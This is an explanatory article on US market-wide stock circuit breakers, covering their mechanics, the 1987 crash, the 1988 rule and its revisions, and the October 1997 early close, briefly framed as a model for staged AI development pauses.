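# Stock market circuit breakers at 7, 13 and 20 percent, and what they suggest for staged AI pauses

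## How a market-wide trading halt works

A market-wide circuit breaker is a rule that stops trading in all stocks when a stock index has fallen by a set percentage, called the trigger, since the previous day's close. The stop in trading is called a halt. The United States has had a circuit breaker since 1988, the year after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 22.6 percent in a day. The current version has three tiers, based on the S&P 500 index. A fall of 7 percent (Level 1) halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13 percent (Level 2) halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20 percent (Level 3) closes the market until the next trading day. These percentages date from 2012, and only Level 1 has ever been triggered, on four days in March 2020. People know how Levels 2 and 3 would work in a real collapse only from the rulebook and drills.

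The rule interests people who want a way to slow AI development in steps. Under a staged AI pause, governments or developers would agree in advance on a measure of danger, and limits on development would tighten each time it passed a fixed level. Stock markets already operate under a similar scheme every trading day. The thresholds are public, nobody has to vote during a crisis, and the rule covers how trading restarts.

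### Some market terms

A stock index tracks the prices of a group of stocks. The S&P 500 covers 500 large US companies, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average covers only 30. The circuit breaker rule uses the S&P 500 as its reference value, so a halt depends on how far that index falls. Index futures are contracts on the future level of an index. They trade on other exchanges, chiefly the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), for most of the day and night, so after bad evening news futures can drop hours before the stocks open in New York.

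The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998) defined liquidity as the ability to buy or sell something quickly and in volume without moving its price much. Much of the liquidity in stocks comes from market makers, firms that offer to buy and sell a given stock all day and earn the small gap between the two prices. When prices move sharply, a market maker risks buying shares that are about to lose more value, so it offers to trade fewer of them at a wider gap, and liquidity tends to fall when sellers most need it.

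Margin calls can make a fall in prices worse. Many investors buy stocks with borrowed money, or hold futures against a cash deposit called margin. When prices fall, the broker demands more cash, and an investor who cannot provide it has to sell, which pushes prices down further.

Each exchange starts the day's trading in a stock with an opening auction. It collects buy and sell orders before 9:30 a.m. (all times here are Eastern), then matches as many as it can at one price. After that, trading is continuous, and the exchange tries to match each new order with those already waiting. A reopening auction restarts trading in a stock after a halt in the same way as the opening auction.

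### What regulators want from a halt

A market under enough strain will stop on its own in a disorderly way. Orders pile up on one side, exchanges suspend one stock after another, computers fall behind, and one market closes while another stays open. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets described the circuit breaker as a substitute for such stoppages, an orderly halt planned in advance and common to all markets.

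The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the stock markets, hoped that trading halts would restore some balance between buyers and sellers and let information catch up with prices. Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Arthur Levitt, Chairman, U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, told a Senate subcommittee that the purpose was "not to prevent the markets from adjusting prices". He thought markets work best when they are open, and wanted halts kept for the very rare day when the system itself might fail. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022), the order that made the present rule permanent, gives a similar purpose, which is to allow traders and markets time to assess conditions and stress in the system.

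If stocks keep falling when they reopen after 15 minutes, the halt has not failed by the regulators' standard, so long as trading is orderly. Many commentators on circuit breakers assume that a continued fall means the halt failed.

### From the morning calculation to the restart

After the 2020 halts, the exchanges and several large trading firms wrote a study of the rule. Their *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the rule operates, starting in the early morning.

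A securities information processor is a utility that gathers prices and trades from the separate US exchanges into one public stream. At 7:00 a.m. and again at 8:00, its computer system calculates the levels 7, 13 and 20 percent below the S&P 500's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day and sends them to everyone who subscribes to its feed.

At 9:30 the processor starts reading the S&P 500, which updates every second. The index moves only as its member stocks begin to trade, so at first it mixes new prices with the previous day's. Once a reading is 7 percent down, the processor sends a breach message. The exchange where each company has its primary listing, usually the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) or Nasdaq, then sends a halt message for every stock and fund it lists. In 2020 there were more than 9,000 such stocks and funds across the exchanges.

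Options exchanges also halt under their own rules, which in 2020 stopped trading in about 900,000 separate contracts. Much US stock trading happens off exchanges, inside brokers' own systems, and sellers could move their orders there if a halt covered only exchanges. FINRA's *6121. Trading Halts Due to Extraordinary Market Volatility*, a rule of the brokers' self-regulatory body, requires member firms to stop quoting and trading off-exchange as soon as the halt is public.

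In 2020, CME, which did not take the stock processors' feed, halted futures by hand. Its staff joined a conference call that the NYSE opened when a halt looked likely, and stopped the contracts when they heard the announcement. Since October 2020, futures have restarted after ten minutes, five minutes before stocks, which gives traders a price for the whole market before they have to price individual stocks.

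No stock changes hands during the halt, which lasts at least 15 minutes. According to the NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024), the exchange still accepts orders for the reopening auction in the stocks it lists, and traders may change or withdraw orders already waiting. Each stock on the NYSE has a designated market maker, a firm that runs its auctions. The firm normally does this by computer, but it can set the price by hand if the orders are badly lopsided, which can take longer. On NYSE Arca, an all-electronic sister exchange, the software looks for a price within a preset range. If it finds none, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later. Other exchanges wait for a stock's primary exchange to reopen it before they trade it, so the market reopens stock by stock over several minutes.

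### A worked example

Suppose the S&P 500 closed on Monday at 6,000. The table gives the triggers for Tuesday.

| Tier | Fall from Monday's close | Index level | If reached before 3:25 p.m. | If reached at 3:25 p.m. or later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7 percent | 5,580 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| Level 2 | 13 percent | 5,220 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| Level 3 | 20 percent | 4,800 | Market closes for the day | Market closes for the day |

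On Tuesday the index touches 5,580 at 10:40 a.m., 7 percent below Monday's close of 6,000, and trading stops until 10:55. Stocks reopen, and by noon the index has climbed to 5,800. It then falls 7 percent from there, to 5,394, but trading continues because the exchanges measure every fall from Monday's close, Level 1 can halt trading only once a day, and 5,394 is still above the Level 2 trigger. At 1:10 p.m. the index reaches 5,220, and trading stops for another 15 minutes. From 1:25 on, only Level 3 is left. If the index touches 4,800, even at 3:59, the market closes for the rest of the day.

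In another example, the index is down about 5 percent through Tuesday afternoon until 3:30 p.m., when it plunges to 5,160, which is 14 percent below Monday's close. This passes both the Level 1 and Level 2 triggers, but trading continues, although the same fall ten minutes earlier would have halted it.

The SEC defends this cutoff as a way to secure a fair and orderly close at 4:00 p.m. Mutual funds, for instance, need closing prices to value their own shares, as Levitt stressed in 1998. A late halt also leaves little time to reopen stocks. A halt that began at 3:24 would end at 3:39, and the NYSE runs no reopening auctions after 3:50. A stock that hasn't reopened by then stays halted until the closing auction.

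A Level 3 halt, triggered by a 20 percent fall in the index in a day, makes no allowance for the close and ends trading for the day. The SEC reasoned that any event able to cause such a fall would force traders to rework their strategies, and that they would need the rest of the day to do it. It also acknowledged that no data exist on how markets would respond. Each stock's last recorded sale would become its official closing price, and trading would resume at the usual time the next day without anyone having to certify that the danger had passed. On the NYSE's exchanges with early sessions, trading would resume at 4:00 a.m.

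The rule has several limits. It applies only to falls, so a rise of any size does not halt trading. The speed of a fall doesn't matter, so a 7 percent drop has the same effect whether it takes one second or five hours. The count also restarts every morning. An index that lost 6 percent a day for five days would fall from 6,000 to about 4,400, losing more than a quarter of its value, without triggering a halt.

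Market-wide halts depend on a single index, the S&P 500, and the exchanges have worried about its reliability. The MWCB Working Group considered replacing it with a traded product, such as a futures contract or a fund that tracks the index. It decided against this because one large order can briefly distort the price of a single product, while an index of 500 stocks is much harder to move. The group still called the index calculation a single point of failure, because only S&P Dow Jones Indices ran it and no outside body kept an independent backup. The company ran the calculation in three data centers, in New Jersey, Chicago and London, and said it intended to set up such a backup.

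The 2022 order also requires the exchanges and the most important trading firms to take part in tests of the halt messages, with the firms doing so at least once a year. The exchanges must send the SEC a report within six months of any halt, and a market fall of more than 5 percent triggers a review even without a halt.

### Single-stock pauses and price limits

Two other mechanisms often get mixed up with the market-wide rule, partly because news reports call all of them circuit breakers.

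The limit up-limit down pause applies to one stock at a time. During the trading day, a stock can trade only within a band around its average price over the past five minutes. According to an NYSE fact sheet (2015), the band for a large stock is 5 percent either way for most of the day. If the stock stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds, its primary exchange must stop trading in it for five minutes. The band moves with the price, so a stock can lose far more than 5 percent in a day if it falls gradually. A sudden rise triggers a pause just as a sudden drop does. These pauses do not trigger a market-wide halt, no matter how many stocks are paused. The MWCB Working Group considered whether they should, but found too few such pauses before the 2020 halts to settle the question.

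A price limit, used for index futures overnight, forbids trades beyond a set price but leaves the market open. S&P 500 futures may not trade more than 7 percent down between 6:00 p.m. and 9:30 a.m. If the limit is 5,580, nobody can sell at 5,570, but anyone who finds a buyer at 5,580 or above can still trade. An NBC Miami explainer described this as a halt that lasts until buyers appear at the limit price. It can feel like a halt, because there are often many sellers and no buyers at that price.

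The market-wide rule covers only the regular session, from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but stock trading is expanding toward 24 hours a day. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026) reports that Nasdaq has permission to go from 16 hours a day to 23. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) provides for a fixed price band around each stock from 9:00 p.m. to 4:00 a.m., generally 20 percent either way, with an expected start on December 6, 2026. A stock that hits its band at night does not pause automatically, though its primary exchange may decide to halt it until morning. The exchanges describe the bands as a temporary measure while they collect evidence, and *Extended Trading Hours*, from the securities industry's trade association SIFMA, still lists circuit breakers for continuous sessions as an open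 question. For now, a single stock may fall 20 percent overnight, while futures on the whole index must stop at 7 percent.

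## The 1987 crash and the first halt rule

US exchanges adopted the first market-wide circuit breaker in October 1988, a year after a crash in which several of them had stopped trading at different times and for different reasons. On Monday, October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent, to 1,738. It gained 102 points on Tuesday, but the markets came closer to breaking down that day than they had on Monday. The first halt rule was largely a response to Tuesday's events.

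### Selling by formula

President Reagan appointed a panel to investigate the crash. Its report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988) is usually called the Brady Report, after the panel's chairman, the investment banker Nicholas Brady. The panel traced the start of the fall to Wednesday, October 14, when the government published poor trade figures and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. The Dow lost more than 250 points from that Wednesday through Friday.

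Portfolio insurance, a trading strategy used mainly by pension funds, then required a large volume of further sales. A computer model set the share of a fund to hold in stocks and lowered it as the market fell. Managers usually adjusted by selling index futures, which was quicker and cheaper than selling hundreds of stocks. A typical model called for selling more than 20 percent of a portfolio after a 10 percent fall in the market.

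Managers ran between $60 billion and $90 billion this way. By Friday the market had fallen about 10 percent. The panel calculated that a fall of that size should already have led them to sell at least $12 billion of stocks or the equivalent in futures, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Other traders could see that the remaining sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at a lower price.

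Some of the backlog came from people overruling their computers. In *The Fog of Battle*, Harvey (2007) recalled interviewing traders after the crash as a junior SEC staffer. Some told him they had held off selling the week before because they expected prices to bounce, and had to catch up on Monday.

Most of this selling began in the futures market in Chicago, and index arbitrage spread it to the stock market in New York. An index future normally costs slightly more than the stocks in the index. When heavy selling pushes the future well below the price of the stocks, an arbitrageur buys the future, sells the stocks and keeps the difference. The trade brings the two prices back together, but it also turns heavy selling of futures into heavy selling of stocks.

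How much these strategies contributed to the crash is disputed. Staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal futures regulator, found no evidence for the common argument that the two strategies together had caused the fall (CFTC 1988). *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987* puts index arbitrage at only about 9 percent of the NYSE's volume on the Monday. In a later history for the Federal Reserve, Carlson stressed that problems in the trading systems and falling prices had made each other worse. The case for a halt rule rests mostly on the problems in the trading systems, which are much less disputed.

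### Two days of unplanned halts

On Monday morning, sell orders so outnumbered buy orders that 187 stocks, 8 percent of the NYSE's list, did not open on time. The stock indexes still used Friday's prices for those stocks, so they were too high. Futures looked extremely cheap by comparison, and arbitrageurs sent in orders to sell stocks at whatever price they could get. The stocks opened far lower, and the arbitrageurs got much less for them than they had expected.

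The NYSE's electronic order system fell behind as well. Investors entered orders for 396 million shares that day, and the printers on the trading floor could not keep up. Traders did not know whether their orders had gone through. Harvey reported that some sent the same sell order again before the close and later learned that both had been carried out. After about 2:00 p.m., many arbitrageurs stopped using the system. With little arbitrage to keep prices in the two markets in line, futures dropped far below stocks, which scared off potential stock buyers. The Dow lost almost 300 points in the last 75 minutes.

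The Dow rose nearly 200 points early on Tuesday, but the buyers had gone by midmorning. S&P 500 futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. At their low, they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the actual index was near 1,700. By then the NYSE had barred brokers from using its order system for index arbitrage on their own account, so there was little arbitrage to close the gap.

By midday, 77 of the S&P 500's stocks, a quarter of the index by value, had stopped trading in New York. The Chicago Board Options Exchange suspended trading at 11:45 because its rules required at least 80 percent of the stocks behind its main index option to be open. CME suspended index futures at 12:15, partly because of the stock halts and partly because of a rumor that the NYSE was about to close, but the NYSE stayed open.

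False rumors also spread that clearinghouses had failed. A clearinghouse guarantees the trades on an exchange, collecting money from members whose positions have lost value and paying it to those whose positions have gained. On Monday the futures and options clearinghouses had required their members to deposit $3 billion, and under their rules they did not pay the winners until the next day. On Tuesday two large firms waited until after 3:00 p.m. for $1.5 billion that CME's clearinghouse owed them. Banks had already become reluctant to lend to firms that might not be paid. The Federal Reserve had announced before the opening that it would supply the financial system with cash, and the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought the outcome could have been far worse if it had not.

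The Dow rose 125 points in the first 45 minutes of CME's 50-minute suspension, then lost almost 100 in the half hour after futures reopened. The panel thought prices rose because the suspension had cut off most of the portfolio insurers and removed an alarming price from traders' screens. That is plausible, but it is based on about an hour of trading on a chaotic day, and companies were also announcing plans to buy back their own shares. More of those announcements turned the market around at about 2:00 p.m.

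### The argument for a planned halt, and the objections

Brady's panel concluded that jammed order systems, scattered trading suspensions and market makers who did not answer the telephone had already acted as circuit breakers that week. The panel thought it better to design a halt in advance than to rely on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

The panel expected a planned halt to give firms time to settle their debts and find out who was solvent, and to give buyers time to appear. It also hoped that publishing the rule in advance would make portfolio insurers stop assuming they could always sell huge amounts quickly, and so change how they behaved before a crash. The panel admitted that a halt could trap investors and interfere with hedging, but it considered those drawbacks unavoidable in a violent market.

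This argument is strong for a day like October 20, when the markets were already stopping. It does little to justify a halt when prices are falling but trading still works, so the case for a halt rule depends heavily on where the trigger is set.

In July 1988 the NYSE and CME jointly proposed halting trading for one hour after the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours after it fell 400. The Los Angeles Times' *Plan for Market Circuit Breakers Draws Criticism* (1988) reported objections from Wall Street. Jeffrey Lane, president of the brokerage firm Shearson Lehman Hutton, thought a halt after 250 points would come too late, when the market was already broken. Robert Kirby, who had served on Brady's panel, called such a distant trigger "tokenism".

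Jack Barbanel, who ran futures trading at another brokerage, thought halts made panics worse, and said that prices had fallen even faster in Chicago and Hong Kong after their exchanges reopened. Hong Kong is his better example. Its stock exchange did not reopen until October 26, 1987, and share prices ended that day a third below their level of a week earlier. But a closure of several days is very different from a one-hour halt. An NYSE spokeswoman also said that setting the restart time in advance, as the plan did, would help to calm investors.

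Other market professionals warned that orders would pile up during a halt and make it hard to find a fair reopening price. The board of the National Association of Securities Dealers, which supervised trading outside the exchanges, had voted against the idea in March and again in May.

### The rule of October 1988

The SEC approved the plan on October 19, 1988, exactly a year after the crash, as a trial that it then renewed each year. The 250-point trigger was then about 12 percent of the Dow, and the 400-point trigger about 19 percent. Trading in stocks, options and index futures would stop together. If a trigger was reached late in the day, the exchanges had a shortened reopening procedure so they could still produce closing prices.

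The rule would have stopped trading on Monday, October 19, 1987, the first of the two days that inspired it. The Dow had closed the previous Friday at about 2,246, so the first trigger would have been 1,996 and the second 1,846. The Dow fell below the first before 2:00 p.m. and below the second later that day.

On Tuesday the rule would have measured the Dow's fall from Monday's close of 1,738, putting the first trigger at 1,488. At 12:30 p.m., with the options and futures exchanges shut and rumors of failed clearinghouses, the Dow stood just above 1,700, only about 2 percent down. The rule would not have halted stocks on the day its writers most feared. Futures had fallen past the equivalent of the first trigger, but the rule counted only the Dow. A halt on Monday might have changed Tuesday completely. Even so, an index's fall since the previous close is a rough measure of whether a market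 is about to stop functioning.

### October 13, 1989

The rule's first serious test came within a year. On the afternoon of Friday, October 13, 1989, news broke that a buyout of United Airlines' parent company might lack financing. The Dow fell 190.58 points, or 6.91 percent, to 2,569.26, with most of the drop in the last 90 minutes. A further drop of about 59 points would have triggered a halt.

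Smaller, separate measures did take effect that afternoon. According to *Securities and Futures Markets* (1990), a review by the GAO, Congress's audit office, S&P 500 futures hit a price limit at 3:07 p.m., 12 points down. Nine minutes later the Chicago Board Options Exchange, which had no such limit, closed for the day. CME lifted its limit at 3:30, and by 3:45 futures had fallen to the next one, at 30 points. Officials of the options exchange said the futures limit had sent them more selling than they could handle, and CME officials said the options exchange's closure had then sent selling back to them. As in the crash two years earlier, the exchanges were stopping at different times and pushing sellers onto each other.

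The SEC and the CFTC each studied the same trading data from the day of the crash but disagreed about what it meant. The SEC concluded that computerized selling of whole baskets of stocks, including index arbitrage, had made the fall faster and worse. Its staff had noticed that this selling was heaviest when prices fell most. The CFTC replied, in effect, that other selling also rose at those moments and made up the larger share, so the basket trades could not explain the fall.

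The SEC thought it hard to show that the limits and closures had slowed the decline, but saw no harm from them. The CFTC found no sign that they had calmed prices during the day, and concluded that restricting one market had made the unrestricted ones more volatile. The GAO judged that the data fitted both agencies' accounts of the basket trades, and noted that each agency had reached the conclusion it had favored since 1987. It added that one afternoon's trading could not show what causes large price swings. However, statements by the exchanges' own officials support the CFTC on the narrower question of coordination.

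### How fixed triggers shrank

The 1988 rule set its triggers in points, so each trigger became a smaller percentage of the Dow as the Dow rose. The percentage is the trigger's points divided by the previous close. By October 13, 1989, when the previous close was 2,760, the 250-point trigger equaled a drop of only 9.1 percent. The table continues the calculation to January 1997.

| Date | Dow | 250 points as a share | 400 points as a share |
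|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | about 2,100 | 12 percent | 19 percent |
| October 13, 1989 | 2,760 | 9.1 percent | 14.5 percent |
| July 1996 | about 5,600 | 4.5 percent | 7 percent |
| October 18, 1996 | 6,094 | 4.1 percent | 6.6 percent |
| January 24, 1997 | 6,696 | 3.7 percent | 6.0 percent |

By 1996 the second trigger, meant for a fall almost as bad as the 1987 crash, was about as sensitive as Level 1 is today, though nobody had decided that it should be. The President's Working Group had foreseen the problem in May 1988 and expected quarterly reviews to keep the triggers near 12 and 20 percent. According to the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the two regulators were concerned about the procedures by 1995, but the triggers stayed at 250 and 400 points until 1997.

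The market came close to an unnecessary halt on March 8, 1996, when the Dow was down 217 points at its lowest, or 3.85 percent. A further drop of 33 points would have closed every US stock market for an hour. Market officials told the SEC that trading had been heavy but orderly, with none of the strain of 1987.

The first amendment, in July 1996, kept the triggers but halved the halts, to 30 minutes and one hour. The SEC reasoned that traders could now get and respond to information much faster. The exchanges also dropped the shortened reopening procedure, so a one-hour halt that began after 3:00 p.m. would now run past the close. In October 1997, such a halt ended trading early.

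In October 1996 the SEC pressed the exchanges to agree on higher triggers and asked for proposals by February. They chose 350 and 550 points, which the SEC approved for one year on January 31, 1997 (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval To Proposed Rule Changes*, 1997). The exchanges described the new triggers as falls of 5.4 and 8.5 percent, assuming a Dow of about 6,500. But the Dow had closed at 6,696 a week before the approval, and at that level the triggers were falls of 5.2 and 8.2 percent. The Dow had tripled since 1988 while the triggers had risen by about 40 percent, so restoring the original 12 and 19 percent would have required triggers of about 800 and 1,270 points.

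### Why the change came late and fell short

Part of the answer is probably that the old numbers stayed in force unless somebody acted. The Working Group expected quarterly reviews, but to change the triggers, each exchange had to file a proposal and its regulator had to approve it. A trigger written as a percentage would have adjusted with the market without a new filing or approval.

The exchanges also had to change their rules together. Halting stocks does little good if futures keep trading, as events in 1987 and 1989 had shown, so most of the stock and options exchanges made their 1997 proposals conditional on the others adopting the same change. The futures exchanges had to make matching changes under a different regulator, the CFTC. Coordination was the main strength of the 1988 rule, but it also made the rule slow to amend.

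Setting the triggers in points also made the politics harder. Representative Edward Markey wrote to the SEC in December 1996 that falls as large as the proposed triggers could badly disturb investors. He pointed out that 550 points was more than the Dow had lost in the 1987 crash. The SEC answered that the 508-point fall in 1987 had been 22.6 percent of the Dow, while 550 points was now about 8.2 percent. Markey's wish for an earlier halt was reasonable, and Lane and Kirby had shared it in 1988. But the triggers he was defending had become low in percentage terms unintentionally, as the market rose. The SEC called the exchanges "cautious" and conceded that the new triggers were still lower, in percentage terms, than those of 1988.

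There was also little pressure to update the rule quickly, because it had never halted trading and so its outdated triggers had not harmed anyone. Another NYSE rule, the sidecar, suggests that minor disruption may not have been enough to prompt a change. It held computerized basket orders in a separate file for five minutes whenever S&P 500 futures fell 12 points, a figure chosen to match CME's first price limit. CME later widened its limit to 15 points and then to 25, but the NYSE left the sidecar at 12, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. The sidecar went off 37 times in 1997 alone, but a five-minute delay to one kind of order was easy to tolerate. A halt of the whole market was harder to tolerate, and after the first one the SEC reported a "quick consensus" for higher triggers.

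That first halt came on October 27, 1997, nine months after the triggers had gone up to 350 and 550 points. The Dow had kept rising, so by then those triggers equaled falls of 4.5 and 7.1 percent, nearly the same percentages as 250 and 400 points in July 1996.

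## 27 October 1997, when the rule closed the market early

On Monday, October 27, 1997, the circuit breaker halted US stock trading for the first time, then halted it again less than an hour after the first halt began. The second halt started at 3:30 p.m., and the rule required it to last an hour. Because the market normally closed at 4:00 p.m., trading ended 30 minutes early and resumed on Tuesday at the usual time. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), an article from a US stock exchange, the rule did not halt trading on any other day before 2020, so until then regulators had only this one day to learn from.

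### The day by the clock

Currency crises had been spreading through Southeast Asia for months before they reached Hong Kong in the week of October 20. Short-term interest rates there rose sharply on Thursday as Hong Kong defended its currency's fixed rate against the US dollar, and the city's main stock index fell 10.4 percent in a day. US stocks were expensive by historical standards, and large investors began to worry that a slump in Asia would cut American profits. The Dow lost about 4 percent over Thursday and Friday, closing the week at 7,715. Monday's two triggers were therefore a 350-point drop, to about 7,365, and a 550-point drop, to about 7,165.

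Hong Kong's stock market fell another 5.8 percent before New York opened on Monday. The table shows the Dow's movements through the day, using times and prices that SEC staff later compiled.

| Time | Fall since Friday's close | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11:30 a.m. | 183 points, 2.4 percent | Low of the morning |
| 12:00 p.m. | 115 points, 1.5 percent | Partial recovery |
| 1:59 p.m. | 344 points, 4.5 percent | Within seven points of the first trigger |
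| 2:10 p.m. | 273 points, 3.5 percent | Rebound |
| 2:36 p.m. | 354 points, 4.6 percent | First halt, for 30 minutes |
| 3:06 p.m. | | Stocks start to reopen |
| 3:30 p.m. | 550 points, 7.1 percent | Second halt, which closes the market |

The morning was bad but not unusual, since the Dow had been down by more at some point on six earlier days in 1997. Smaller restrictions took effect during the day. The sidecar delayed computerized basket orders at 11:00 a.m., and S&P 500 futures hit price limits at 11:14 a.m. and 1:20 p.m.

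Stocks reopened smoothly at 3:06, and for about three minutes the Dow barely moved. Futures restarted at 3:07, once stocks making up half the S&P 500 by value were trading again. At around 3:10 the futures began to fall, losing 15 points, or about 1.7 percent, in eight minutes, and stocks followed. The Dow reached the second trigger at 3:30. After the last trades had come through, it was down 554.26 points at 7,161.15.

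This was the largest fall in points in the Dow's history, but at 7.18 percent it was only the tenth largest in percentage terms since 1915. Liu (1997) reported in *Dow's drop sparks curbs* that some traders cheered when the first halt began, while other investors felt crippled because they could not change their positions. One market strategist told Liu that the drop was orderly, but a fund manager disagreed, saying in effect that no 500-point fall could be orderly.

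Foreign markets fell again overnight. Hong Kong lost 13.7 percent, and London was down more than 9 percent at its worst. New York opened lower on Tuesday, and by 10:06 a.m. the Dow had dropped another 188 points. Heavy buying then lifted it above Monday's close by 10:25. The Dow finished the day up 337 points, or 4.71 percent, recovering about three-fifths of Monday's loss. The NYSE and Nasdaq each traded more than a billion shares, a record for both.

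It is hard to credit the early close with the rebound, because stocks had also bounced back on the next trading day after the falls of October 19, 1987, and October 13, 1989, when no circuit breaker halted trading. Some commentators argued instead that the early close had prevented a rebound on Monday itself. SEC staff asked the largest trading firms about this and found no sign of big buy orders waiting at 3:30.

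### What the SEC staff found

Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, asked his staff to reconstruct the two days. They collected trading records for the 30 Dow stocks and the ten largest Nasdaq stocks, and used them to identify the biggest buyers and sellers. They then interviewed traders at the 12 most active brokerage firms and the three most active mutual fund groups. SEC economists measured how fast prices fell and how much it cost to trade, and compared the results with the previous Thursday, October 23, when prices had followed a similar but milder course.

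The staff concluded that the first trigger was much too low, even after the increase of early 1997. The 350-point drop was only 4.54 percent, and the Dow had fallen that much on 11 earlier days since 1945. Every firm interviewed agreed. None reported panic selling by its own customers, and trading systems were coping, without backlogs on the scale of 1987.

The staff thought the first halt was harmless but of little use. Brady's panel had expected a halt to give firms time to settle debts and find out who was solvent, but in 1997 no firm was short of cash, so there was little to find out. A few firms used the half hour to check whether their orders had gone through, and most had their traders wait.

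The speed of the reopening also suggests that the market had not needed to stop. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets reported that half of the S&P 500 stocks on the NYSE were trading again within two minutes, and 90 percent within seven. At the ordinary morning opening on October 23, reaching the same percentages had taken six and 14 minutes. Few orders had piled up during the halt, so the reopening auctions had little to match. The Working Group called the halt unnecessary, a harsher judgment than that of the SEC staff, who called it "benign".

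Calling the first halt "benign" may be a little generous. It did no visible damage while it lasted, but it delayed trading until 3:06, too late for a one-hour halt to end before the close. Another 200-point fall would therefore end the day's trading. Most traders told the SEC staff that they had worked this out during the halt and assumed it would happen. A few firms had customers who asked them to sell faster once the market reopened.

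All the traders interviewed thought a 7 percent fall should not have closed the market. One firm lost more than $1 million because it could not close out a custom-made index option before trading stopped. Few such contracts expired that day, but nearly all the traders believed that an early close on a day when many expired could have caused severe losses at a large number of firms. There was also confusion about what to do with customers' orders still waiting at 3:30. The SEC staff later issued a bulletin telling brokers to hold ordinary orders for the next morning and cancel those meant to be filled at the closing price.

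Some traders blamed the early close for the overnight falls abroad. The staff thought it might have contributed, but pointed out that foreign markets had also dropped sharply after the US falls of 1987, 1989 and 1991, when no circuit breaker had closed New York.

### Whether the triggers pulled prices down

A trigger may speed up the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who fear that a halt will trap them hurry to sell before it starts, buyers hold back, and prices reach the trigger sooner. Economists call this the magnet effect. The SEC's economists looked for it in the speed of the fall and in effective spreads, roughly the gap between buying and selling prices that traders actually paid. The figures below are for S&P 500 stocks, and the spreads cover only those on the NYSE.

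| Period on October 27 | Average fall per minute | Effective spread per share | Spread on October 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 1:03 p.m. | 0.01 percent | 10.6 cents | 11.5 cents |
| 1:03 to 2:35 p.m. | 0.03 percent | 12.9 cents | 8.9 cents |
| 3:06 to 3:30 p.m. | 0.10 percent | 18.1 cents | 9.7 cents |

For the first trigger, the staff called the evidence mixed. Prices fell faster in the early afternoon than in the morning, several firms saw buyers withdraw as the trigger approached, and a few saw customers sell more. But the Dow came within seven points of the trigger at 1:59 and then rebounded by about 70 points, which is hard to explain if the trigger was strongly drawing prices down. The fall did not steadily accelerate after that. It was fastest at about 2:16, twenty minutes before the halt, and had slowed at 2:34.

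The staff also argued that a rush to sell would have raised trading volume just before the halt, and that volume had not risen. They compared the 17.7 million shares traded on the NYSE between 2:30 and 2:36 with the 18.4 million traded in the previous ten minutes. But the first period was only six minutes long, and volume per minute rose 60 percent, from about 1.8 million shares to almost 3 million. Computerized selling of stock baskets also jumped, from 5 percent of volume between 2:20 and 2:30 to 27 percent in the last six minutes. Firms that sold this way said that their models did not include the triggers, so the jump may have had another cause. Still, the volume figures are much weaker evidence against a magnet effect than the staff thought.

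The evidence that a trigger pulled prices toward it is stronger for the second trigger, and nearly every firm said that this pull was strong. Stocks fell ten times as fast after the reopening as they had in the morning, and spreads were almost twice those of the same period on October 23. Traders said the plunge in futures signaled that the second trigger was close. Customers who had bought on earlier dips now waited. At least one firm moved all its remaining hedging sales into futures, where it could trade more cheaply, and the staff thought that other sellers might have done the same to finish before the close.

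The sharpest drops came at around 3:12 to 3:14 and again at 3:24 to 3:25, with calmer spells between them and just before 3:30. If traders had been rushing to sell before the trigger, the fall should have been fastest at the end. The firms also could not separate the effect of the trigger from that of the early close. Traders may have minded a halt much less than losing their last chance to trade that day. If so, a second halt that left time for a normal close might have caused less of a rush. The SEC staff concluded that the second trigger "may have had" a magnet effect, and the President's Working Group on Financial Markets thought that it appeared to have had some.

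Both groups acknowledged that one day cannot settle the matter. To measure a trigger's pull, an economist has to know how fast prices would have fallen without it, which nobody can observe. Volatile markets tend to have wider spreads and faster price moves even when no trigger is near. October 23 is a limited comparison because the day was calmer and the Dow never came near a trigger, and either difference could explain the gap in the figures. The final 24 minutes also followed the first market-wide halt in the rule's history, and traders may have behaved differently than they would have if they had been through one before. Later researchers have tested the magnet effect on far more data.

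### The order books during the halt

The traders' accounts in interviews depended on what they remembered or were willing to tell a regulator, and the SEC staff noticed that trading had been somewhat heavier than those accounts suggested. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2000), in *Liquidity Provision during Circuit Breakers and Extreme Market Movements*, used the orders themselves to reconstruct the order books of 100 NYSE stocks at roughly half-hour intervals from Friday afternoon to Wednesday's close. They compared these with similar periods in July and September.

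An order book is the list of limit orders waiting at an exchange. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell shares at a stated price or better, while a market order trades at once at the best price available. Limit orders supply much of a market's liquidity, because anyone selling at once needs somebody's standing offer to buy.

The Dow had lost 350 points by the first halt without any unusual shortage of limit orders, which supports the SEC staff's view that the market was still working. The NYSE continued to accept new orders and cancellations during the halt, but traders entered and withdrew far fewer orders than in comparable periods, and they withdrew more than they entered. The average number of shares on the buy side of a stock's order book fell by about 2 percent. By the end of the halt, 15 of the 100 stocks had no buy limit orders, up from four at the start.

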